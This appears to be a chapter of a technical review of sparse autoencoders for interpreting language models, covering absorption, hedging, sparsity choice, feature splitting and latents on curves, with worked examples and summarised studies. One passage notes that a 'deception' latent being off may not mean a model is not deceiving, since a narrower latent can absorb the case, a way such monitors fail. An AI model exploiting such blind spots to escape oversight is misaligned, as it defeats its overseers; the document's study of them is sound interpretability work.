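### Latent values as regression weights

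Take a dictionary whose writing vectors all have length 1, and an activation $x$ on which a known set $S$ of latents is active. The columns of the matrix $D_S$ are these latents' writing vectors. The best values $z$ for the latents minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty:

$$\|x - D_S z\|^2 + 2\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

(The factor 2 only keeps the algebra tidy.) At the minimum the derivative is zero, so $D_S^\top D_S\,z = D_S^\top x - \lambda\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. If none of the active writing vectors is a weighted sum of the others, this gives

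$$z = (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}(D_S^\top x - \lambda\mathbf{1}).$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the standard formula for regression weights. The activation is the outcome, the writing vectors of the active latents are the predictors, and the entries of the activation are the cases. A latent's value is therefore its weight in a regression that includes all the other active latents, and the penalty shrinks the weights.

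For example, let $x = (1, 0.5)$ and let latent A have the writing vector (1, 0). If A is the only active latent and there is no penalty, its value is 1. Now add latent B with the writing vector (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the two writing vectors is 0.6, and B's dot product with $x$ is 1, the same as A's. Then

$$z = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.625\\0.625\end{pmatrix}.$$

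This is the two-predictor formula from regression, $(1 - 0.6\cdot 1)/(1 - 0.36)$. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ would lower A's value to 0.9 when A is alone and to about 0.56 when B is also active.

How much A loses depends on the activation.

| Activation | Value of A alone | Value of A with B available | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
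| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

On its own, A has the same value on all four activations. With B in the dictionary, A is weak on (1, 1), so a researcher who ranked texts by A's value would see them in a different order. In the top row, ordinary regression would give B a negative weight, but SAE latents cannot go below zero, so B stays off. This constraint rules out suppressors with negative weights, but others are still possible. For example, if B's writing vector were (−0.6, 0.8), its dot product with the activation (0.8, 0.6) would be 0, but B would still get the value 0.75.

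### What a single pass misses

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a condition that the best values in this regression satisfy. Leaving out the bias, it is

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(d_i\cdot x - \lambda - \sum_{j\neq i}(d_i\cdot d_j)\,z_j\Big),$$

where $d_i$ is the writing vector of latent $i$. Each value is the latent's match with the input, minus its overlap with the other active latents and minus the penalty. In the example, A's match is 1 and its overlap with B takes away $0.6\times0.625$, which leaves 0.625. Because every value depends on the others, an exact solution has to find them all together, usually by repeated correction.

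An SAE's one-pass encoder cannot do this, because its reading vectors are fixed. In the table, A's correct value is $x_1 - 0.75\,\max(0, x_2)$, so A's reading vector would have to be (1, −0.75) when B is on and (1, 0) when B is off. A vector fixed at (1, −0.75) gives the right value for (1, 0.5) but gives 1.375 instead of 1 for (1, −0.5). Training can only find a compromise, which presumably depends on how often A and B are active together in the training text.

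A single pass is exact if all the writing vectors are perpendicular. Dorrell mentions a looser case, in which no two writing vectors have a positive dot product, but this allows at most twice as many latents as dimensions, far fewer than most SAEs have. In the theory that Shi and colleagues review, a layer needs a width of nearly $k^2$ for a single linear map to read back every combination of $k$ concepts, while sparse optimisation, which solves for all the values together, can succeed with a width proportional to $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. An SAE's encoder is somewhere between the two, since it applies a nonlinearity after its linear map.

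### Absorption

So far the dictionary has been fixed. In training, the writing vectors change too, and an SAE can reduce its penalty by changing what each latent represents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.) But this latent is off on the token "short", where another latent that responds to variants of the word "short" is active instead.

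The model still encodes that "short" starts with S, and the "short" latent carries this information. Its cosine with a probe for "starts with S" is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly on this token as the main latent usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the word's first letter and set each latent to zero in turn. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the right letter. When they first removed the probe's direction from this latent, zeroing what remained had no significant effect.

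This is absorption, in which a broad latent fails to fire where a narrower latent covers the case. The L1 penalty encourages it. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length 1, and that the activation for the word "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. With one latent for each direction, both latents have the value 1, and the L1 penalty is 2, up to a constant factor. If the narrow latent instead has the writing vector $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, also of length 1, it can rebuild the same activation alone with the value $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly and have a penalty of 1 on other words that start with S. Turning the broad latent off therefore lowers the penalty by 0.59 on every occurrence of "short".

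The penalty falls steadily as the narrow latent takes over the broad concept. If it takes over a share $\delta$ of $f_1$, the total penalty is $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which is 2 for $\delta=0$, 1.62 for $\delta=\tfrac12$ and 1.41 for $\delta=1$. Gradient descent can therefore lower the penalty at every step toward full absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the narrow latent's writing vector may become longer than 1, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. That overstates the reduction, since any SAE can lower its penalty by lengthening its writing vectors and shrinking its values, but the conclusion is the same.

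Absorption is the same change of basis as in the first section. The narrow latent's writing vector changes from (0, 1) to a multiple of (1, 1), and the broad latent's reading vector changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1). The broad latent still writes the "starts with S" direction, but it now reads "starts with S and is not *short*".

### When absorption is partial

In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on sums of four perpendicular directions, one per concept. When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one concept occurred only with another, absorption appeared between their latents, and the other two latents stayed correct.

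Absorption became partial when the strength of the broad concept varied.

| Strength of the broad concept | Strength of the narrow concept | Value of the broad latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

These numbers are consistent with the narrow latent supplying about 0.78 of the broad direction whenever it is on, and the broad latent adding the rest. The broad latent's value is then a residual, as in regression, so reading 0.22 as the strength of the broad concept would understate it by a factor of more than four.

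Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy isn't strict. When the narrow concept occurred without the broad one in 5 percent of its appearances, the broad latent's value was 0.67 with both concepts present and 1.00 with the broad concept alone. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that has no L1 penalty but limits how many latents can be active. Under that limit, covering two concepts with one latent allows another latent to be active.

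### Measuring absorption in language models

First letters make a convenient test because every token's first letter is known. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues identified one or more main latents, adding another only if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then collected the tokens that an ordinary probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents were off, and estimated how much each active latent contributed to the model's preference for the correct letter. They counted a token as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeded every other's by at least 1.0 and that latent's cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens starting with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

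Absorption occurred in every SAE tested. These included hundreds from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, and others trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, and it varied greatly between letters.

The measure probably underestimates the rate of absorption. It misses cases where the main latent is weak but not off, and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because in later layers the model has already moved information about the first letter to another position in the text. On the other hand, spelling is likely to produce a lot of absorption, because "short" always starts with S. The rate could be lower for concepts with looser hierarchies.

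### Hedging

Absorption arises when an SAE has enough latents for both concepts. If it has too few, it instead mixes correlated concepts into one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this distortion hedging, and first studies it in SAEs with a single latent and data with two perpendicular concepts.

| How the second concept occurs | What the single latent learns |
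|---|---|
| Independently of the first | The first concept only |
| Only with the first | The first plus some of the second |
| More often with the first than without it | The same, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Less often with the first than without it | The first minus some of the second |

In every case, the ideal latent for interpretation would represent only the first concept. SAEs with two latents learned both concepts correctly in the bottom two cases, so the mixing there came from having too few latents.

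The cause is the squared error. Suppose the first concept occurs alone in 30 percent of inputs and together with the second in 10 percent, always at strength 1. If the latent represents only the first concept, the average squared error is 0.10, because the reconstruction lacks the second concept in the 10 percent of inputs where both occur. A latent with the direction (0.96, 0.29) lowers the error to 0.07. It puts a little of the second concept into the reconstructions of inputs that lack it, but this adds less error than leaving the concept out everywhere. Omitting a predictor from a regression causes the same problem, as with adult weight in the blood-pressure example.

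Absorption and hedging therefore have different causes and respond differently to the size of the dictionary.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | Enough for both concepts | Too few |
| What changes | The broad latent's reading vector and the narrow latent's writing vector | Both vectors of one latent |
| A wider dictionary | Makes it worse | Makes it better |

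To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old latents had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones learned, the old latents' writing vectors should change along the new latents' directions. The hedging degree is the size of this change minus the size of the change along 64 random directions. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it was highest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried. The decline with width is more convincing than the exact level, because random directions are a rather weak baseline. The new latents lie where activations vary a lot, so ordinary drift in training may also favour their directions.

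Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it learned to respond to CSS files, which set the appearance of web pages. Of the old latents, the one for "rel", a piece of HTML code used mainly to link such files, lost the most of this new direction from its writing vector. Its top examples would have suggested the label "rel" both before and after the change, but its writing vector had also contained some of the CSS direction, and it lost part of that only because the new latent was added.

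### The number of active latents

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its L0, the average number of latents active per token. Many SAEs control L0 indirectly through an L1 penalty, while a BatchTopK SAE sets it directly by keeping only the largest latent values in each batch of tokens. Researchers have usually treated the choice as a matter of preference between fewer active latents and better reconstruction.

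Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that training an SAE with the wrong L0 makes its latents wrong. They ran a small simulation with five perpendicular concepts, an average of two of which were present at a time. One concept was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four other concepts each took on a component of the correlated one. With a negative correlation they took on a negative component, and with no correlation they didn't mix. The SAE had a latent for every concept, so this hedging came from too few active latents, not too few latents overall.

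A larger simulation had 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned them exactly. At an L0 of 18 some latents were mixtures of concepts, and at 5 all of them were. The mixtures at 5 had a lower squared error (2.73) than the true directions limited to five active latents (4.88), so training had not failed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove in a simple case that the true directions are not even a local minimum when L0 is too low, so gradient descent moves away from them. These results undermine the usual comparison of SAE designs by reconstruction error at a given L0, which would reject the correct dictionary here.

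The SAE still learned the right concepts when L0 started too high, at 20, and fell to 11 during training, but when L0 started too low, at 2, and rose to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end.

The true concepts in a real model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs with sparse probes on over 100 classification tasks. They trained the SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The probes did best at an L0 of around 200. The average overlap between writing vectors also began to rise sharply when L0 fell below about 200. In the simulations, this overlap was smallest at the true L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so if the true L0 is around 200, their latents contain parts of correlated concepts.

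But the estimate depends on what one tests. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues found that latents for first letters were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values. Latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. The SAEs in the two studies differ in design as well as in L0, so the numbers are not directly comparable. They still fit a suggestion by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that one L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. If so, a dictionary may have no single correct L0.

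A high enough price on active latents can also remove narrow latents altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider an input that contains $k$ related concepts at once, such as apple, banana and pear. Each concept's direction is a shared "fruit" direction of length 1 plus a part of its own of length $\alpha$. Using $k$ narrow latents costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is now the price of each active latent. Using only a "fruit" latent costs $\lambda$ plus a squared error of $\alpha^2k$, which is cheaper when

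$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha=1$, the threshold is 2 with two fruits and 1.25 with five. With one fruit, the broad latent never gives a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, although here the broad latent replaces the narrow ones, whereas in the "short" example a narrow latent stops the broad one from firing. In SAEs trained on simulated data, the switch occurred where the formula predicts in 12 of 16 settings. The other four kept a mixture of broad and narrow latents, which the formula does not cover.

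### Which latents can coexist

Dorrell gives a more general account of which latents can stay together. It applies to an ideal dictionary, one that minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty and finds the best values for each input without the limits of a one-pass encoder. If no small change can improve the dictionary, then any two latents $d$ and $e$ must satisfy

$$1 - \cos(d, e) \;\le\; \max_{\text{inputs with } d \text{ off}} \frac{\text{value of } e}{\text{average value of } e},$$

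where the cosine is between their writing vectors and the average includes the inputs on which $e$ is off. For perpendicular writing vectors the left side is 1. So there must be at least one input on which $d$ is off and $e$ is at or above its own average.

Now let $d$ be "dog" and $e$ be "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, and the right side is zero. The left side is zero only if the two writing vectors are identical. So an optimal dictionary can't contain both a broad latent and a narrow one that occurs only with it, whatever the angle between their writing vectors.

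The reason is that absorption lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. If the writing vector of "labrador" tilts slightly towards "dog", the value of "dog" can fall by a matching amount whenever "labrador" is on. Inputs where "labrador" is on without "dog" would prevent this, because cancelling the tilt would require a negative value of "dog", which isn't allowed.

Absorption removes the conflict by making the latents mutually exclusive, so that "dog" covers only the dogs without a latent of their own. Feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace the broad one, has the same effect. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" satisfy the condition easily if their writing vectors are perpendicular and some inputs contain none of them. Dorrell derives a related condition for concepts that have no latent. If the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador",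 hedging occurs, meaning the "dog" latent must take on some of the labrador direction.

Dorrell tested the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On the kind of web text used to train the SAE, 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5 percent of tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs among them violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the total to 77 million pairs, again with no violations. English Wikipedia also produced no violations, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code did.

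In the violating pairs, the relation between two latents can change with the text. One latent responds to foreign expressions in English text, such as "résumé" or "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French text it is on so often that some grammatical latents, such as one for "as" and "like", are never active without it. On English web text, one of these grammatical latents was active 2,129 times, 2,115 of them without the foreign-word latent. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces in prose is on throughout the indentation, and one of the latents nested inside it responds to islands and beaches in ordinary prose. These pairs form hierarchies only on the new text, so an SAE trained on French or code would have to divide the concepts differently.

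Changing the layer had a similar effect. Dorrell applied the layer-8 SAE to other layers of GPT-2 small on the same web text and found 146 violating pairs in layer 4 and 22 in layer 6, but none in layers 7 and 9.

All 14 million pairs passed the test on training text, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because a pair often needs only one suitable token to pass. Suppose "labrador" is active on 1 percent of tokens, always at the same strength. That strength is 100 times its average, so a single token where it is active without "dog" is enough for the pair to pass. The test therefore rules out strict hierarchies but not the looser ones that led to partial absorption in the simulations. Unrelated latents also pass, so the result does not show how many hierarchies absorption removed. Dorrell also ran a stricter test on the 25 latents closest to failing, checking each against up to 100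 others at once. None failed on the web text, French or German, but 2 failed on code and 3 on Python alone.

### Labels that depend on other latents

The latent for "starts with S" would be easy to mislabel. A researcher who looks at the texts that most activate it will see words beginning with S and call it "S-words". An accurate label would be "S-words that no other latent covers", but the examples can't show this because the words the latent misses never appear among them. A test on new text would reveal the gap only if it included "short" or another absorbed word. Different SAEs also absorb different letters to different degrees, so two latents labeled "S-words" in different SAEs may have different exceptions.

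This is a particular problem for monitoring. If a latent labelled "deception" is off, it may mean that the model isn't deceiving anyone, or that a narrower latent for one kind of deception is on instead. It is also a problem for steering, because "short" is a good description of when the absorbing latent fires, but raising that latent's value also pushes the model towards "starts with S". When L0 is too low, a latent can contain the negative of a concept that rarely occurs with its own, so steering with it would push the model away from that other concept.

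The total amount that the latents contribute to a direction stays the same however it is divided among them. For the word "short", separate latents contribute $1\times1 = 1$ unit of the "starts with S" direction. After absorption, the merged latent contributes $1.41\times0.71 \approx 1$ unit. Chanin and colleagues propose a version of their absorption measure that uses these contributions instead of removing latents one at a time. But the calculation requires a "starts with S" direction from outside the dictionary, such as one from a probe trained on labelled words.

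## What changes when the dictionary grows

Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and that number affects what each latent means. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on the MLP layer of a small language model. In the smallest SAE, with 512 latents, one latent was active on all text in base64, a code that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, three latents covered the same text. One responded mainly to letters in base64 and another mainly to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that decode to readable text, though the researchers saw no pattern in it at first. An SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

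When a latent splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting, the narrower latents can also have different effects on the output. The letter and digit latents promote mostly the same next tokens, but the digit latent promotes other digits much less than the letter latent does. This is because the model's tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token, so a single-digit token is normally followed by something else. The smallest SAE had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose that promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the largest of the three SAEs, a version for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and a latent for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

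Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which dictionary learning would find if the dictionary were large enough. A smaller dictionary would then be a summary of this set, and its size would only determine the level of detail. If so, splitting should stop at some size, and each latent in a large dictionary should be a special case of one in a smaller dictionary. But they found that latents can merge as well as split, so the relation between two dictionaries is more complicated than a tree.

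It is also hard to decide which latents are related. Bricken and colleagues linked two latents if their values were similar enough on the tokens where one of them was active. Other researchers call one latent the parent of another if the second is active only when the first is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this test can pair unrelated latents. In one of their SAEs, a latent for expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", counted as the parent of a latent for political words such as "Republican", because it was weakly active on them. Another latent, active on 20 percent of all tokens, counted as the parent of most latents with a recognisable meaning. Their own test also requires the writing vectors of both latents to match the direction of the narrow concept, which they estimate with a probe.

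### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, their term for a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the number of latents each time from 768 to 98,304. They then used a method called stitching, in which they inserted a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error.

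If adding a latent to the smaller SAE lowers the reconstruction error, the latent supplies something that SAE had missed; if the error rises, the latent overlaps with those already there. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and an old latent already reconstructs it perfectly. Adding a copy of that latent contributes another (1, 0), so the reconstruction becomes (2, 0) and the squared error rises from 0 to 1. The old latent's value does not fall to compensate, because each latent keeps the value its own encoder computes.

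Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used a shortcut. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the highest cosine similarity between its writing vector and any writing vector in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, latents that scored below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and latents that scored above 0.7 tended to raise it. They called the low-scoring latents novel latents and the high-scoring ones reconstruction latents.

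Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest, and adding all of them to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest writing vectors in the smallest SAE had a cosine of only about 0.3 with its own. The average error of the smallest SAE rose from 2.70 when this latent was inactive to 3.29 when it was active. In the SAE that contained the latent, the error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

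A reconstruction latent has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of joining them. One reconstruction latent can resemble several latents in the smaller SAE, and several reconstruction latents can resemble the same one, so Leask and colleagues swapped whole groups of connected latents at once. These swaps almost always lowered the number of latents active per token. According to the paper's main text, they also lowered the error on average, but according to a caption in the appendix, they generally raised it. The researchers converted the SAE with 768 latents into one with 12,288 in four stages by adding novel latents and then swapping groups.

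The novel latents show that the small SAEs were incomplete, so a larger dictionary does more than divide existing latents. The boundary between novel latents and versions of old ones is less certain because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the threshold divides a continuous range of cosines. Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.4 when they compared two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. A latent with a cosine of 0.5 would therefore count as new information in GPT-2 but as a version of an old latent in Gemma.

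### Latents made of other latents

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that they combine those latents. The coloured shapes from the first section illustrate why training favours this. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular writing vectors of length 1, representing a blue square takes both latents at value 1, for a total activation of 2. A single "blue square" latent, also with a writing vector of length 1, can represent it at value 1.41, so adding that latent lowers the total, as with "short" in the previous section.

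The sparsity penalty therefore turns off both "blue" and "square" on blue squares. The "blue" latent now responds only to blue circles and blue triangles, and "square" only to red and green squares. This resembles absorption, but neither concept is a special case of the other, and they can be independent. In the dictionary with nine latents, one for each coloured shape, no latent stands for blue or for square.

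To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the writing vectors of another SAE. They used the 49,152 writing vectors of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each writing vector. A language model wrote descriptions of the meta-latents.

| Latent | Descriptions of its meta-latents |
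|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists; famous people; space and astronomy; Germany; electricity; words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities; words starting with R; Ireland; sports leagues |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance of the writing vectors. To check the descriptions, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, where chance is 20 percent. The four wrong options were random latents, though, so recognising the general topic was often enough to choose correctly.

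The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest writing vector from such an SAE and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE rebuilt the large SAE's writing vectors almost as well as before. Many latents in the large SAE are therefore approximately sums of a few latents from a small one.

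Latents seem to combine more in larger dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained meta-SAEs on dictionaries of several sizes, with a quarter as many meta-latents as latents. In standard SAEs, the writing vectors shared more structure as the dictionary grew, and the meta-SAE explained 55 percent of their variance at the largest size. With the Matryoshka design, which trains a series of nested dictionaries together, the explained variance stayed roughly constant across sizes and reached only 42 percent. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalised an SAE during training whenever a meta-SAE could easily rebuild its writing vectors, but this lowered the paper's measure of blending by only 7.5 percent. How much latents combine therefore depends on the training method as well as the model.

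The Einstein latent may still be a proper unit. The meta-SAE leaves 45 percent of the variance unexplained, and Shi and colleagues note that it was trained only on writing vectors, without any test of when the latents fire or what they do. Einstein was a famous scientist born in Germany, so we would expect the model's activation for his name to include directions for fame, science and Germany. The model could use the rest of the latent for facts about Einstein that do not apply to other German scientists. To settle this, one would have to remove the explained and unexplained parts separately and compare the effects on the model's answers.

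Splitting and combination also make it harder to compare dictionaries by scoring one latent at a time. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measures how strongly each latent's writing vector engages parts of the model such as its attention heads. If a concept's direction is divided among several latents, each has only part of the original effect and may fall below the threshold for importance. The paper suggests this as one reason a smaller share of latents passed its tests in Llama-3.1-8B's dictionary of 32,768 latents than in Gemma-2-9B's dictionary of 16,384. Leask and colleagues trained probes on the single best latent for each of eight classification tasks and found no consistent relation between accuracy and dictionary size. They advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

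### Whether splitting stops

An SAE can split a latent even when the data contain no more features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with artificial data in 100 dimensions. Each data point was one of two fixed centres plus random noise in every direction, so there were only two true features. For every sparsity penalty strength up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower total of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two. With more latents, some will happen to match the noise in any given data point.

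The same work found a possible real case in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. A yes-or-no property of the names' positions was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences, and these sets hardly overlapped and had no recognisable theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different causal roles.

Dorrell explains that if there is no limit on the number of latents, the best dictionary can give every activation a latent of its own. Suppose two latents with different writing vectors are active on one activation. A single latent pointing straight at that activation could rebuild it equally well with a smaller total value, just as "blue square" needed 1.41 instead of 2.

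Activations can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the SAE's bias, a fixed vector added to every reconstruction. If the strengths of colour and shape are fixed, the coloured shapes produce nine possible activations on nine rays, and splitting ends with the nine-latent dictionary. If blue and square can vary in strength independently, blue squares alone lie on many rays and splitting can continue.

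The sparsity penalty limits how many latents are useful. In the formula from the previous section, a latent's value $z$ adds $2\lambda z$ to the loss. Suppose the current dictionary leaves an error vector $e$ on some activation. A new latent pointing along $e$ reduces the squared error by about $2\|e\|z$ when $z$ is small, so it lowers the total loss only if $\|e\|$ exceeds $\lambda$. Dorrell shows that once no activation has an error longer than $\lambda$, extra latents cannot help. In one simulation, the data formed a cross with four rays in a plane, and a dictionary with 30 latents used only four of its latents.

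In real activations, nearly every token has a slightly different direction, so an unlimited dictionary would be closer to a list of the training data than to a list of the model's true features. But this is only the limit for an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty. Leask and colleagues trained their SAEs on 300 million tokens, so even the largest had only about one latent for every 3,000 tokens. At that size, a latent has to be useful on many tokens, and we can't infer from the limit which groups of tokens the latents will cover.

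Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three small tasks that required deciding whether the number of ones among four bits was odd, then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on these networks. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off when the L1 penalty was 0.1 or more, but kept growing over the whole range when it was 0.01. With a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed the features altogether.

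Their count is not simply the number of latents in use. They first compute each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activity over the dataset, and then

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Two latents with equal shares give $F = 2$, while shares of 90 and 10 percent give only 1.38. A plateau in $F$ therefore means the activity has stopped spreading over more latents, but a larger dictionary may still contain extra latents that are rarely active. The SAEs also used the same vector to read and write each latent, unlike most SAEs for language models. The experiment shows that splitting can level off on a simple task with a strong enough penalty, but not that it does so in a language model.

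### Latents that divide up a curve

Some concepts may have no natural number of latents. Hours of the day and days of the week each form a cycle, and temperatures and years each form a continuous range. A model can represent such a concept as a curve, with each value at a different point.

Suppose the hours of the day lie on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary spaces the writing vectors of its $n$ latents evenly around it. An hour exactly halfway between two neighbouring latents needs both of them, and their values add up to $1/\cos(180°/n)$, compared with 1 for an hour that lies on a latent.

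| Number of latents | Range of hours on which each is active | Highest total value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 hours | 1.41 |
| 8 | 6 hours | 1.08 |
| 24 | 2 hours | 1.01 |

Every additional latent lowers the penalty a little, and each latent covers a narrower range. A researcher might label one latent "morning and early afternoon" in the first dictionary and "around nine o'clock" in the last, even though the circle is the same in all three.

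In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. This could prevent an SAE from learning rarer concepts, because dividing a common curve again may reduce the loss more. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents represented only 3 million different concepts, because most of the latents represented a single common curve. But when the researchers also varied the distance of the points from the centre, the SAEs did not divide up the curve and the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues do not know which case is closer to real language models.

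In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves in Llama-3.1-8B for concepts such as ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. The curves affect the model's behaviour. Moving an activation from the average for "Wednesday" towards the average for "Thursday" smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers.

An SAE can represent such a curve in three ways. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve, and their values change together along it. In "shattering", each latent covers a separate stretch of the curve. In "dilution", many overlapping latents cover the curve, and no small group of them is enough. In simulations with known curves, SAEs with few active latents per input shattered the curves, those with an intermediate number captured them, and those with many diluted them.

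Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of Llama, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. None captured the curves compactly. The reconstruction of a curve kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Most of the SAEs represented calendar years with some latents for the decade and others for the final digit, each active once every ten years. A researcher looking at one of these latents alone could easily miss that it belongs to a representation of years in order.

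The researchers also tried to find latents that belong to the same curve. Grouping latents by the similarity of their writing vectors did not work correctly for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping them by whether they tend to fire together or separately, after accounting for the other latents, worked better. Latents that tile the same curve often have a strong negative relation, because a text about Monday activates one and a text about Friday activates another.

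This makes the stitching results harder to interpret. Leask and colleagues called a latent novel if its writing vector was unlike any in the smaller SAE. Such a latent could represent a concept that the smaller SAE missed, but it could also represent a new section of a curve that the smaller SAE already partly covered. In both cases the latent adds information and lowers reconstruction error, so the lower error can't be used to distinguish them.

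### Is splitting like Simpson's paradox?

In the kidney-stone data, dividing the patients by stone size reversed the comparison between treatments. Feature splitting also divides a broad group into narrower ones. One of the narrow latents can have an association with an outcome that is opposite to the broad latent's, but they cannot all have one.

In a constructed example, a small dictionary has a latent for medical texts. A larger dictionary splits it into one latent for patient leaflets and another for research abstracts, which are never active on the same text. The dataset has 100 leaflets, 100 abstracts and 100 other texts. The outcome is whether readers find a text easy, which they do for 90 percent of the leaflets, 40 percent of the abstracts and 50 percent of the other texts.

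| | Medical | Leaflet | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy texts when the latent is active | 65% | 90% | 40% |
| Difference from all texts where it is inactive | +15 points | +45 points | −30 points |
| Difference from the non-medical texts only | +15 points | +40 points | −10 points |

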